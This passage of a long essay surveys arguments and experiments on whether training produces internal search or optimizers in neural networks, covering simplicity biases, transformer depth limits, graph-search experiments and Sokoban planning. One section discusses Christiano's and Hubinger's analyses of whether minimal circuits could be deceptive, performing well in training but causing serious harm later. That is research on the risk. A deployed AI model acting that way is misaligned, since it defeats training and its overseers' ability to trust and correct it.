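In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes argues that evolution is better compared to the engineers who build an AGI (an AI with general abilities like a person's) than to gradient descent. He compares the genome to the code they write, a person's learning over a lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained network. On this view, the engineers design the learning algorithm, so gradient descent doesn't need to invent a second one.

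He argues that automated design suits algorithms that are very complicated but take little compute to run. An image classifier, for example, has to capture what trucks look like in all their variety, but a computer can run it thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run, so an automated search would need enormous resources to test them. But they rest on a few simple principles, so people can invent them, and people invented all the well-known ones.

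Byrnes also sees a conflict between training a network to start with a lot of knowledge and training it to learn from a new textbook. The more of the textbook's contents the weights already hold, the less the network gains by learning from it. A language model trained on a large part of the internet may therefore benefit less from a powerful run-time learner than a newborn child does.

A commenter on the essay accused Byrnes of ignoring the bitter lesson. Byrnes replied that the lesson is an argument against writing facts about the world into programs, not against writing learning algorithms: "Every positive example in Bitter Lesson is a human-written learning algorithm". This is slightly inaccurate, because Deep Blue relied on search, though people wrote that too. Arthur Conmy draws the opposite conclusion in *Motivating mesa-optimization*. He finds the argument for internal optimizers reasonable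 partly because of the bitter lesson and partly because existing systems with fairly simple architectures can do complex things. He adds that this may not convince everyone and that an actual example would be extremely useful.

Byrnes is right about Sutton's examples, but they can't show what gradient descent is unable to find. The best counterexample is GPT-3's in-context learning, which nobody wrote into the program. Byrnes had described AGI as something that can read a book and then understand the subject better, and commenters pointed out that GPT-3 can do this with a short article. Byrnes conceded that GPT-3 "sorta" learns things in its earlier layers and applies them in later ones, but he doubted that such learning could build up knowledge indefinitely, because GPT-3 can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

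This concession matters for premise 4 because, if training can produce a modest learner that nobody designed, the remaining disagreement is about how powerful such a learner can become. Byrnes expected a search learned by a network to be very inefficient, because a network must build everything from operations such as matrix multiplication, while a programmer can choose data structures that suit the task. He guessed that the learned search might be orders of magnitude slower. One commenter thought that a well-chosen architecture would keep the slowdown far below a factor of ten. Neither had measurements, and both were mainly concerned with AGI. Even a very inefficient search could be worth having for a puzzle that requires looking only a few moves ahead.

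Jacob Cannell thinks AI will take over its own design from people entirely. His 2021 essay *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* describes a repeated pattern in which researchers build increasingly complicated systems until a simpler, more general one replaces them. Deep networks replaced such systems in computer vision, and transformers later replaced many specialised architectures. Each time, automated optimization took over work people had been doing. People still design the architecture and the version of gradient descent, but Cannell predicted that models would begin to reconfigure both for themselves during the 2020s.

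This idea is more radical than an internal optimizer that searches for good outputs, because the network would be redesigning how it learns. Cannell said only that it was quite possible, and he acknowledged that research on automating these choices did not yet dominate the field. The pattern he describes could also have arisen because people kept inventing better general methods. Byrnes regards the transformer as one such invention.

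The commenter who raised the bitter lesson offered a possible example of automated invention, in which an evolutionary search had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method of improving predictions of future reward. Byrnes answered that the search had chosen only one part of the algorithm, the loss function, while people had written the thousands of lines of code around it. He calculated that the search supplied at most 104 bits of the design, and its designers had made sure existing methods were among the options.

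## Whether training favours short programs or fast ones

A training method that prefers simple solutions might produce a model that searches even when the tasks hardly vary, because a procedure for finding good actions can be much shorter than a list of them.

Hubinger and colleagues claim that base optimizers generally prefer less complex algorithms. They regard an internal optimizer as a compressed version of the policy it carries out, because training has to encode only how to search for the policy. Training can also leave out many relevant details of the environment if the network can work them out at run time. They expect the most compression when these details vary greatly but one strategy handles them all, as tree search does in chess and Go. A classifier trained on random noise could not be compressed this way, because no rule is shorter than the list of answers.

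Wentworth puts the argument in terms of weight space, the set of all possible settings of a network's weights. If a policy depends on only a few weights, the rest can take any value without changing the behaviour, so many settings produce that policy and training is more likely to arrive at one of them. In a network with 1,000 weights that each have two possible values, a policy that needs 100 weights fixed can be produced by 2⁹⁰⁰ settings, while one that needs 200 fixed can be produced by 2⁸⁰⁰. The more compact policy takes up about 10³⁰ times as much of the space.

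This argument compares one policy with one other, which can be misleading. If one person holds 100 lottery tickets and a million people hold one each, the person with 100 is more likely to win than anyone else but will almost certainly lose. Vendrov made a similar point about a network consisting of a single square matrix. Some matrices lose information about their input, and he granted that each of these simpler behaviours may take up more of the space of possible matrices than any one of the others. But a randomly chosen matrix almost never loses information. To know whether training will find a compact search, we would also have to know how many less compact policies fit the training data equally well.

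### One maze, two prices

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with a maze. The network has to output a path from start to finish, and training contains only one maze. Take two invented figures: the path passes 2,000 junctions with two ways to go at each, and a general maze solver takes 500 bits. Storing the path takes one bit per junction, or 2,000 bits. The solver is a quarter of that length, so a strong enough preference for short descriptions would produce it, and it would then solve every other maze too, although training never rewarded that. If the path had 400 junctions, the stored path would be shorter than the solver.

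The comparison changes if running time also counts against a program. Replaying the stored path takes 2,000 steps. The solver has to explore dead ends, so suppose it visits 50,000 cells.

| | Length in bits | Steps | Total cost at 0.01 bits a step | Total cost at 0.1 bits a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored path | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,020 | 2,200 |
| General solver | 500 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 5,500 |

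The solver and the stored path are equally favoured when the penalty per step is about 0.03 bits. With 100 mazes of this size in training, the stored paths would take 200,000 bits, and the solver would be favoured until the penalty reached about 4 bits per step.

Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour internal optimizers if it penalizes description length, and to disfavour them if it penalizes running time. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger compared this to the trade-off a programmer makes when speeding up a function by storing its past results, which uses more memory. Filan asked him whether optimizers are also short in the "languages" that matter for neural networks, such as the size of the weights or the number of layers. Hubinger said he didn't know, but guessed that search was not very hard to write in weights. He agreed that selecting for few layers would work against it.

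### A fixed budget

Vendrov thinks the argument relies on the wrong measure of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does a job, doesn't measure how long the program runs. By this measure, one of the simplest ways to sort a list is bogosort, which shuffles the items until they are in order. For ten items, that takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. People often write short programs because their time costs more than the computer's, and Vendrov suspects this makes search seem more natural to them than it is.

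Vendrov describes gradient descent, by contrast, as adjusting the numbers in a calculation of fixed size, with perhaps 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Because the size is fixed, any computation the network uses to compare options is unavailable for judging the situation well. He therefore expects training to produce something closer to a diffuse bundle of heuristics. He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where heuristics would not help much and a preference for short programs could be decisive.

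With a fixed compute budget, the maze solver's 50,000 visits are no disadvantage if they fit into a forward pass. If they don't fit, the network can't run the solver, however short its program is. Whether training favours the solver therefore depends largely on how efficient a learned search can be.

Wentworth's reply is mainly about this efficiency. A search can produce its own shortcuts, Wentworth argues, by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. Suppose that measuring the straight-line distance to the exit adds 100 bits to the maze solver and cuts its visits to 5,000. It then beats the stored path until each step counts as almost half a bit, about 15 times the earlier threshold. This shortcut could fail in a maze with long dead ends next to the exit. Wentworth also points out that a search can call itself. A program planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can first use the same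 procedure to find a route to Sacramento. The same short piece of code can then solve many subproblems and store the answers to those that recur. This favours a search that accepts any goal over one with a single goal built in, though a network without a loop would need separate layers for each repetition.

This moved Vendrov towards expecting algorithms like A*, but not towards thinking that training selects for short programs. Both positions seem reasonable, because Wentworth had shown that a general search can run on little compute, not that gradient descent favours short programs. Part of the disagreement was also about what to call a searcher. Vendrov would hardly use the word for a network that took five steps of gradient descent through a space of a billion numbers, since most of the work would be in choosing where to start.

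### The genome as a bottleneck

Evolution did have to produce people from a short description. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities and so worth two bits, which makes 6 billion bits in total. An adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections. At four bits per connection, a complete description would be more than 60,000 times as long as the genome. Natural selection could therefore only favour short instructions for building a brain, and the brain had to acquire the responses that the genome had no room to specify connection by connection.

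Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and note that deep learning lacks one, because gradient descent sets every weight directly. Vendrov uses the same contrast to explain why evolution might have selected for search even though gradient descent does not. One reader thought he overrated the funnel's importance, because search seems so useful to people that evolution would have favoured it even without the funnel. Vendrov replied that people owe their success more to language and imitation, which let knowledge accumulate, than to individual skill at search.

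A funnel could still appear in AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this might happen if an automated process had to learn a single policy for designing networks for many different problems. Vendrov mentions another possibility, training spread over many computers with slow connections between them, which would limit how much information each update could carry.

### Simple in which sense

In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger, writing as evhub, argued that a training method's preference for simplicity still matters when networks and datasets are large, contrary to what some people have claimed. His evidence was double descent. As a network gets larger, its error on new data first falls, then rises around the size at which it can only just fit every training example, and then falls again. The networks in the last stage all fit the training data perfectly, so something other than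 fit must explain why the larger ones do better. Hubinger inferred that they are simpler. He argued that if internal optimizers are simple, compressed policies, larger networks should be more likely to contain them.

One reader pointed out that the effect disappears if developers stop training when performance on separate test data stops improving, as they normally do. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that double descent was common enough to support such a surprising conclusion, and expected powerful systems to be too small, relative to their data, to reach the last stage. Shah's expectation matches language models well. GPT-3, for instance, finished training far from a perfect fit to its text.

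In the same discussion, John Maxwell objected that people use "simple" to mean two different things. They may mean that a function is smooth, so that small changes in the input change the output only slightly, or that it has a short description. A line that moves up or down a little at random at each of 1,000 steps is fairly smooth but takes 1,000 bits to describe, while a line that jumps between two distant values at regular intervals is far from smooth but can be described in one sentence. Penalizing large weights makes a network smoother, but Maxwell knew of no argument that it also makes the network's description shorter.

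He also found a gap in the logic. Even if optimizers are compressible and gradient descent finds compressible solutions, those solutions need not be optimizers, just as dogs and cats are both mammals but no dog is a cat. The argument therefore fails as a deduction. It may still have some force as evidence, because learning that a solution is compressible rules out the incompressible alternatives and so makes an optimizer more likely. But it also makes compact heuristics more likely. The grammar of a language, for example, is a compact set of rules that covers endless new sentences, and applying it need not involve search. The argument should compare search with heuristics like these, but it mainly compares search with lists.

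Later research confirms that networks tend to learn simple functions, but often ones that are simple in Maxwell's first sense. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) summarizes findings that transformers typically learn relationships between a few parts of the input before relationships between many, and that larger networks often favour simple solutions more strongly. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the strength of this bias varies with the activation function, the fixed function that each layer applies to its sums. The same bias makes it hard for networks that store pictures to reproduce sharp edges. Yet an edge has a short description, such as "black on the left and white on the right". If training simply favoured short descriptions, edges should be among the first things a network learns.

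### How much data it takes to pay for complexity

A preference for simplicity also has to compete with accuracy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were compressing its training data in two parts, first describing a model and then correcting the model's predictions. Leaving out a constant, the total cost is

L + N × D

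where L is the length of the model's description, N the number of training examples, and D the average number of extra bits needed per example because the model predicts imperfectly. Suppose one model takes 100 bits and wastes 0.2 bits per example, while another takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05. The longer model costs 900 bits more to describe but saves 0.15 bits on every example, so it becomes the better choice after 6,000 examples.

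To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below five. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, while a small watermark was very reliable but could only be used by memorizing many arbitrary patterns. With more training data, the networks moved from simpler clues to more complex ones in the order an ideal compressor would.

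For a large language model, this makes brevity look like a weak reason to expect search. Suppose a set of heuristics takes a billion more bits to describe than a search procedure, and the training text contains ten trillion tokens. The extra length then adds only 0.0001 bits per token. If the heuristics' better predictions save more than that, an ideal compressor will use them. It will also use search if search predicts better, but then the reason is performance, which is the other half of premise 3.

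Limited capacity is a better reason to expect compression in language models. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a network of a given size can store only a limited amount, so training has to get as much performance as possible from the available weights. More data increases this pressure because there is more to store. But this pressure favours compact heuristics as well as search.

### Small weights and short programs

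Vendrov had objected that gradient descent favours small weights, not short programs. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one kind of network these come to nearly the same thing. The networks are looped, which means that they apply the same layers repeatedly for as long as a computation needs, and they store each weight with limited precision. Let K be the length of the shortest program for some function. As K grows, the smallest total weight with which such a network can compute the function approaches a constant times

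K / log₂ K

The logarithm appears because a non-zero weight carries information in its position as well as its value. A program of about a million bits (2²⁰) would need roughly 52,000 weights of the smallest permitted size, each carrying about 20 bits.

If training always found the smallest weights that solved the task, a looped network should learn the 500-bit maze solver, however long it took to run. But the theorem describes only the best possible solution, and Musat does not analyse whether gradient descent reaches it.

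The result is different for ordinary networks, which have a fixed number of layers. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, and relates a weighted sum of the sizes of their weights to the size of the smallest circuit that computes roughly the same function. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT operations with no loops, so a step that occurs a thousand times counts a thousand times. The result covers functions so hard that halving the error takes more than four times as many operations, and Jacot estimates that language models are far inside this range.

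Jacot notes that choosing the smallest circuit works worse than choosing the shortest program when the program's running time is much greater than its length. The maze solver is such a case, since its 500 bits turn into at least 50,000 operations. The stored path needs only about 2,000, so a preference for small circuits favours it. But minimizing the weights guarantees only a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest circuit's size. Here that is about 4 million operations, so the theorem doesn't rule out the solver. Jacot's weighted sum also differs from the penalties developers normally use.

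So the compression argument is more plausible for a network that can loop than for a single forward pass. A language model loops in this sense when it writes out its reasoning and reads it back, as Musat also notes.

Neither theorem directly supports Wentworth's argument, which concerns how much of weight space a policy fills. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) make this idea precise by defining a solution's description length as the logarithm of one over its share of the space, counting all settings that produce nearly the same outputs. A solution that fills one part in 1,024 takes ten bits. They estimated a closely related measure of complexity for Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Models that were more complex by this measure tended to lose accuracy sooner when the researchers compressed them, for example by storing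 each weight with fewer digits.

This is good evidence that the share of weight space reflects how much information a trained network needs. But a program's length depends on the network's architecture, and nobody has measured how long a search procedure is when a network encodes it. Musat also reports that when the weights of ever larger looped networks are drawn independently at random, either almost none of the networks have small weights or almost all of them never produce any output. Musat calls this result partial and cites positive findings for networks without loops. Still, we can't assume that short programs fill most of the space just because they need the smallest weights.

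### Can the smallest circuit contain an optimizer?

If training an ordinary network resembles a search for small circuits, it matters whether the smallest circuit for a task can itself be an optimizer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a version of this question in *Open question* (2018), which asked whether the smallest circuit could be a "daemon", a system with its own goals that predicts well only because doing so serves those goals. He suspected that it never would be, because if a circuit concludes by reasoning that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict. Christiano thought the question mattered mostly as practice for harder ones, because realistic training methods are strongly biased towards simplicity.

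Hubinger and colleagues conjectured more broadly that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be an internal optimizer, but they called this speculative. Christiano's argument doesn't establish it, because the argument only removes the computation that gives the circuit a reason to predict well. The circuit might still have to search for the prediction.

A few months later, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argued that Christiano's hope was probably false. He begins with a collection of tasks, such as classifying an image from some labelled examples. He assumes that the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average score on the collection works by searching for a good model for each task and then running it. He also assumes that on at least one task, the model it finds behaves deceptively, doing well in training but causing serious harm later.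 He then combines the collection into one large task that starts by picking one of the original tasks at random. The expected score on the large task equals the average score on the collection, so the same circuit is still the smallest that reaches that score. There is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively. Although the circuit is as small as possible, nothing makes its search favour the smallest models.

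The proof is mathematically simple, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumptions. One commenter noticed that it works equally well for any property in place of deception, and that it never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. The proof shows how to turn many tasks into one, so it doesn't establish whether the smallest circuit for many tasks would search.

Another commenter doubted that it would. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good image classifier directly, but a finished classifier would be faster than one that has to learn first. The fastest solution might be a giant lookup table, or a series of checks that identify the task and run a ready-made policy. Hubinger replied that a table grows with every problem it covers, while a learning procedure stays the same size. If the procedure takes a million operations and each table entry takes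 100, the procedure is smaller once there are more than 10,000 problems. He added that the smallest solution need not be the fastest, since looking up one entry in a table can be quick even if the table needs an enormous circuit.

Hubinger also gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent. The commenter accepted that a table can't cover an unlimited number of problems, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to beat a search. Each of them is right about some tasks. Fitting a line to numbers is a bowl-shaped problem that a standard formula solves exactly, without any search. But for most bowl-shaped functions nobody knows such a formula, and improving a guess step by step may well take the least computation.

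Even people who believe the conjecture need an exception for tasks with planning built into them. If the task is to reproduce the moves of a chess program that searches, the smallest circuit may have to search too. Predicting text could partly be such a task, because the people who wrote it were often planning.

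## Whether a network of fixed depth can run a search

A network of fixed depth can only run a search that fits within its layers, because a forward pass goes through them once and stops. It can't do a lot of work by repeating a few lines, as a short program can. The simplicity of the architecture may therefore make internal search less likely.

### Rounds of search and layers of weights

Hubinger, posting as evhub, connected double descent with internal optimizers, and a commenter objected that optimization algorithms are simple only because they loop, repeating the same steps for each candidate. A plain feedforward network, in which each layer passes its results to the next, uses each weight once per forward pass, so training would have to produce every round of the loop separately, in a different layer.

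Suppose that one round of a search takes 1 million weights and that a task needs 40 rounds. A feedforward network needs separate weights for each round, or 40 million in total, while a recurrent network needs only 1 million because it feeds its results back into the same layers. If a set of heuristics does equally well with 20 million weights, a preference for compact solutions favours the heuristics in the feedforward network and the search in the recurrent one.

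Transformers only partly avoid this problem. They apply the same weights at every position in the input, but they do so simultaneously, so the calculation at one position can't use another position's result from the same layer. Sharing weights therefore reduces the number needed to examine many candidates at once, but not the number needed to improve one candidate many times. Suppose each million-weight round is one 10,000-weight check repeated for 100 candidates. A transformer that holds each candidate at its own position needs only one copy of the check per round, or 400,000 weights for all 40 rounds. But if each round is a single calculation that needs all its million weights, the transformer has nothing to share and needs 40 million, like the feedforward network.

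Giving up the loop lets a transformer process a whole text at once during training, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. A recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next. The transformer can therefore use more computation, as the methods favoured by Sutton's lesson do.

An unfinished essay, *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, develops the objection by comparing weights with genes. A cell can use one gene to make the same protein many times, and a neuron can fire repeatedly, so a single mutation may be enough to add a loop. The essay also points out that a 2018 paper, which Hubinger and colleagues cite for a bias towards simplicity, measured the simplicity of networks' input-output behaviour, which doesn't show how simple their internal algorithms were.

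### How many steps fit into one pass

Even a network with unlimited weights has a limited serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another in a forward pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from an earlier proof that a transformer can solve only a fairly small class of problems in one pass. This class, TC⁰, contains the problems that a circuit of reasonable size can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Each component of the circuit can read any number of inputs and test whether most of them are true. TC⁰ includes counting, sorting and multiplication, so one pass can still do quite a lot.

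*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit in small transformers. The main task amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations and naming the final orientation. In a single pass, two-layer networks could follow about 8 rotations, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. These ranges can exceed the number of layers because a network can combine neighbouring rotations in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Doubling the number of layers nearly quadrupled the range, but every network had a limit, even though it was given the correct orientation after every rotation during training.

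When He and colleagues instead trained four-layer networks to write down each intermediate orientation, the networks got every list right, including the longest tested, which had 128 rotations. Replacing these orientations with filler before the final answer reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. A search in which each step depends on the previous one faces the same limit, although following rotations isn't itself a search because it involves no choices.

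The theory concerns what a given network can do as its inputs keep getting longer. For inputs of any one length, a large enough circuit could store every answer. So the theory doesn't rule out a model with a hundred layers looking several moves ahead in chess. It does imply that such a model is very unlikely to be able to look arbitrarily far ahead in one pass when each step depends on the result of the one before.

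A single pass provably stays within TC⁰. But the further claim, that no fixed number of layers can follow the rotations through lists of every length, rests on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. This assumption is separate from the Exponential Time Hypothesis about 3-SAT, which AI systems have refuted. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler refutation. Any ordinary computer can follow the rotations quickly, and the only question is whether a shallow circuit can too.

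He and colleagues, writing in September, describe the question as open. Researchers had also relied heavily on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so their confidence in the remaining assumption is not a strong guarantee. Some limits need no such assumption. For example, a transformer that stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits provably can't do much better in one pass than guess whether a long random string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

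Merrill and Sabharwal show that what a transformer can compute depends on how much intermediate text it writes. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer can still solve only problems that need very little memory. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of a fixed number of states, and so it can follow the 60 orientations. In their strongest result, which *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes, the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the length. Transformers can then solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as a fixed power of the length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues,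 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for transformers that store numbers with limited precision.

These results show that suitable weights exist, at least for a transformer that can write, which is only half of premise 4.

### Whether gradient descent can build the search

Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, but it computes each change as if the other weights stayed the same. It therefore does very little to strengthen parts that help only in combination. If each round of a search has a strength between 0 and 1, and the benefit to the network is the product of the strengths, then two rounds at 0.1 give a benefit of 0.01, and strengthening one of them to 0.2 doubles it to 0.02. With 40 rounds at 0.1, the benefit is 10⁻⁴⁰, and doubling that makes too small a difference to affect training.

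Reusing weights doesn't solve this problem. In a recurrent network, strengthening one round strengthens them all, but 40 rounds at 0.2 still give a benefit of only about 10⁻²⁸. The network needs a search whose first round is useful by itself. Looking one move ahead in a game prevents some blunders, whereas a search for a proof may be useless until it finds the whole proof. If the first round helps, a recurrent network gets the later rounds with almost no further learning, while a feedforward network has to learn each of them in turn. One commenter on the essay about evolution similarly argued that training will reinforce an optimization step that reduces the loss even if no other layer carries out such a step.

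Two experiments by He and colleagues show that training may not find a solution that a network can express. The first used another puzzle with 60 states, which a shallow circuit can solve perfectly. Networks that answered in one pass got only a quarter of the longest lists right, because training did not find that circuit. In the second, networks following the 60 orientations could write down only some of the intermediate results, so each written step had to combine two or more rotations, and they did no better than guessing. Networks of the same depth had followed about 30 rotations in one pass when training corrected them after each rotation, so the failure probably came from training rather than a lack of layers.

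### Networks trained to search graphs

The most direct test of reachability is to train a transformer on a task that requires search and see what it learns. Saparov and colleagues did this in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), using graphs, which are collections of points joined by one-way connections. Each problem listed the connections, a starting point and a goal, and the transformer had to name the next point on a route to the goal. Finding a proof from simple if-then rules is the same problem, and training went much the same way when the researchers wrote the connections as English sentences.

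The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly how far the network must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Most randomly generated graphs need a lookahead of only one or two, and a network trained on them did badly at five. So they generated graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and shortcuts were of little use. After training on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 points each, a six-layer transformer was nearly perfect on new problems from all three kinds of graph they tested. Another network, trained on lookaheads up to 12, also handled 13 and 14 but nothing higher.

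Saparov and colleagues then altered the internal activity of the successful networks to find out how they worked. For each point in the graph, the network stores the set of points within reach, and each layer merges these sets. If point 1 leads to point 3 and point 3 leads to point 5, the next layer can record that point 1 leads to point 5, so the distance covered can double with every layer. This method explained almost all the examples they checked in the trained networks, and they did not find it in an untrained one. The network takes any start and goal as input and returns a step towards the goal, without ever listing complete routes. It therefore comes close to general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense, though only for routes in graphs.

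This shows that ordinary gradient descent can produce a search inside a single forward pass, but it did so only under very favourable conditions, and not reliably. For each size of graph, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks with different random starting weights. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that reached 99.5% accuracy within 236 million examples fell to almost nothing. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger networks did not reliably need less training to find the solution.

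Networks still had difficulty learning to search when they were allowed intermediate steps. The researchers also trained networks on depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end and then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough at every size tested, but learning became harder as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 points, larger networks learned from fewer examples but used far more computation overall. Larger networks also had no advantage in a version that alternated between choosing a point to continue from and choosing where to go next, on graphs of up to 45 points.

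Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not learn to search through standard training, although they allowed that much larger ones might. Their networks were tiny, and many used only 16 numbers to represent each position. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 make the forecast look too pessimistic for large models that write out their reasoning and also learn by reinforcement. We can't infer much from those proofs about what such a model can do in one pass.

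Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer an explanation of why the training examples matter so much. They studied a simplified transformer that determines whether two points in a graph are connected. With L layers, it can do this for any graph whose diameter, the number of steps between the two points furthest apart, is at most 3ᴸ. Two layers can handle a diameter of 9, for example. They proved that training on graphs within this limit pushes the network towards the correct algorithm, while training on graphs beyond it pushes the network towards a heuristic that only counts how many connections each point has. When they removed the graphs over the limit from the training data, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm.

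This result counts against the claim that we should expect internal optimizers when weak learning algorithms are applied to hard tasks. If a task is already too hard for the search that would fit in the network, making it even harder can favour heuristics. Search is most likely to develop when shortcuts fail but the network can still solve the problems, and when some problems are easy enough that the first few rounds of search help.

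Theory is more encouraging for the directed version of the task, where Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that two layers are enough for exact depth-first search if the network writes down each point it visits. The first layer copies information from each item in the text to the next, so the entry for a connection's end also records its beginning. The second layer can then use the connections and the written route to choose an unvisited point or to back up. A single layer could do this only if its width grew roughly with the square of the number of points.

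More layers allow the network to look ahead before it commits to a branch. Ma and Sojoudi construct a network with k layers that can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, for any k of at least three. Six layers give 9 steps and ten layers give 129. They also prove that gradient descent, idealized as a continuous process, can train a two-layer transformer to do depth-first search on graphs outside its training data. But the training examples were a carefully balanced selection of records of depth-first searches, so the network learned to carry out a search that people had demonstrated. That is much easier than inventing a search as a way to get the answer right.

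*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that the number of layers needed to determine connectivity grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size, so doubling the graph requires only a constant number of extra layers. Fixed depth therefore seems a mild restriction when, as in all these networks, the input lists the whole graph and the network stores something about every point. A chess network's input can't list every possible position. With about 37 moves available each turn, there are nearly 1.9 million sequences of four moves. The network would have to generate the positions itself and discard most of them early, and doubling the search distance with each layer doesn't help it do that.

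### Looped layers and written reasoning

Von Oswald and colleagues' regression example shows that some optimization steps need very little construction, which is a good reply to the claim that loops can't develop at all. A commenter on the essay about evolution argued that each layer need not discover optimization from scratch, because attention already has nearly the right form. The essay's author first dropped the claim about loops because of such results, but later revived it, arguing that they came from simplified transformers trained on very particular problems. The commenter also conceded that most optimization algorithms might remain out of reach. Attention's resemblance to a regression step offers little help with a search through chess moves.

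Developers can also restore the loop by building looped transformers, sometimes called recurrent-depth models. If a block of ten layers runs 40 times, the network has the serial depth of 400 layers and the weights of ten. Several groups built such language models in 2025 and 2026. Some were worse at predicting text than ordinary transformers that used the same amount of computation and several times as many weights, but did about as well on reasoning tests. Accuracy tended to rise by a similar amount each time the number of loops doubled.

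The objection about weight reuse doesn't apply to these models, and the example with 40 million weights becomes the one with 1 million. The essay about evolution exempts networks with loops from its argument, and its author wrote that they "scare me a bit more". Loops are also one reason to look for planning in the recurrent networks that researchers have trained on the puzzle game Sokoban. But looping doesn't guarantee unlimited search. He and colleagues point out that any fixed number of loops still amounts to a shallow circuit, so the number has to grow with the problem. It is also unclear whether a looped model can keep improving when run for many more loops than in training.

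An ordinary language model can loop by writing out its reasoning, since each new token, or piece of text, takes another forward pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 5,000 tokens can pass a result through as many as 500,000 layers in sequence, reusing the same weights for each token. The weights then need to contain only one round of the search and a way to keep track of it in the text. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a looped transformer can pass on all its internal activity. But a few hundred tokens are enough to describe an attempted solution and explain why it failed.

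Another commenter asked the essay's author whether a long chain of written reasoning was already a looping algorithm. The author agreed that models such as Claude can consider several ideas in words, rank them and choose the best, but distinguished this from an optimization algorithm inside a single forward pass. A written search is easier to find because people can read it, although the text may leave out some of what the network is doing.

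He and colleagues tested how much reasoning models depend on their written reasoning by replacing it with filler once it was finished and making the models answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the accuracy of four openly available models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On one year's problems from the AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the largest model's accuracy fell by 82 points. These losses fit the theory, because filler allows more parallel calculation but doesn't carry results from one pass to the next. They may exaggerate the limits of a single pass, because developers had trained the models to reason in writing, not to answer immediately. They also don't show that the written steps were a search, since erasing the written steps of a long multiplication could reduce accuracy as much.

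Without written reasoning, the largest model solved about a third of the MATH-500 problems, more than any smaller model. But the share of problems that the models could solve only with written reasoning was roughly the same at every size. In these models, greater size seems to have increased what a single pass could do without reducing how often the model needed the loop that written reasoning provides.

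## Evidence from networks trained on puzzles and chess

The best-documented case of planning that nobody programmed comes from a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playing area surrounded by walls. A computer generates hundreds of thousands of them, so researchers can test a network on levels it wasn't trained on.

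### A network without a planner

Two months before Sutton's essay appeared, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* whether a network could learn to plan without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. Their network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. In the version that most later work studies, three layers update this memory by convolution, so each square's numbers depend on those of its neighbours. Before every move, the network runs through these layers three times with the same weights, and it keeps its memory from one move to the next. It learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and a small penalty for each step.

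Guez and colleagues compared it with other general networks and with three whose structure imitates a planning method.

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Levels solved after 20 million steps | Levels solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 80% | 99% |
| Deep residual network | None | 14% | 96% |
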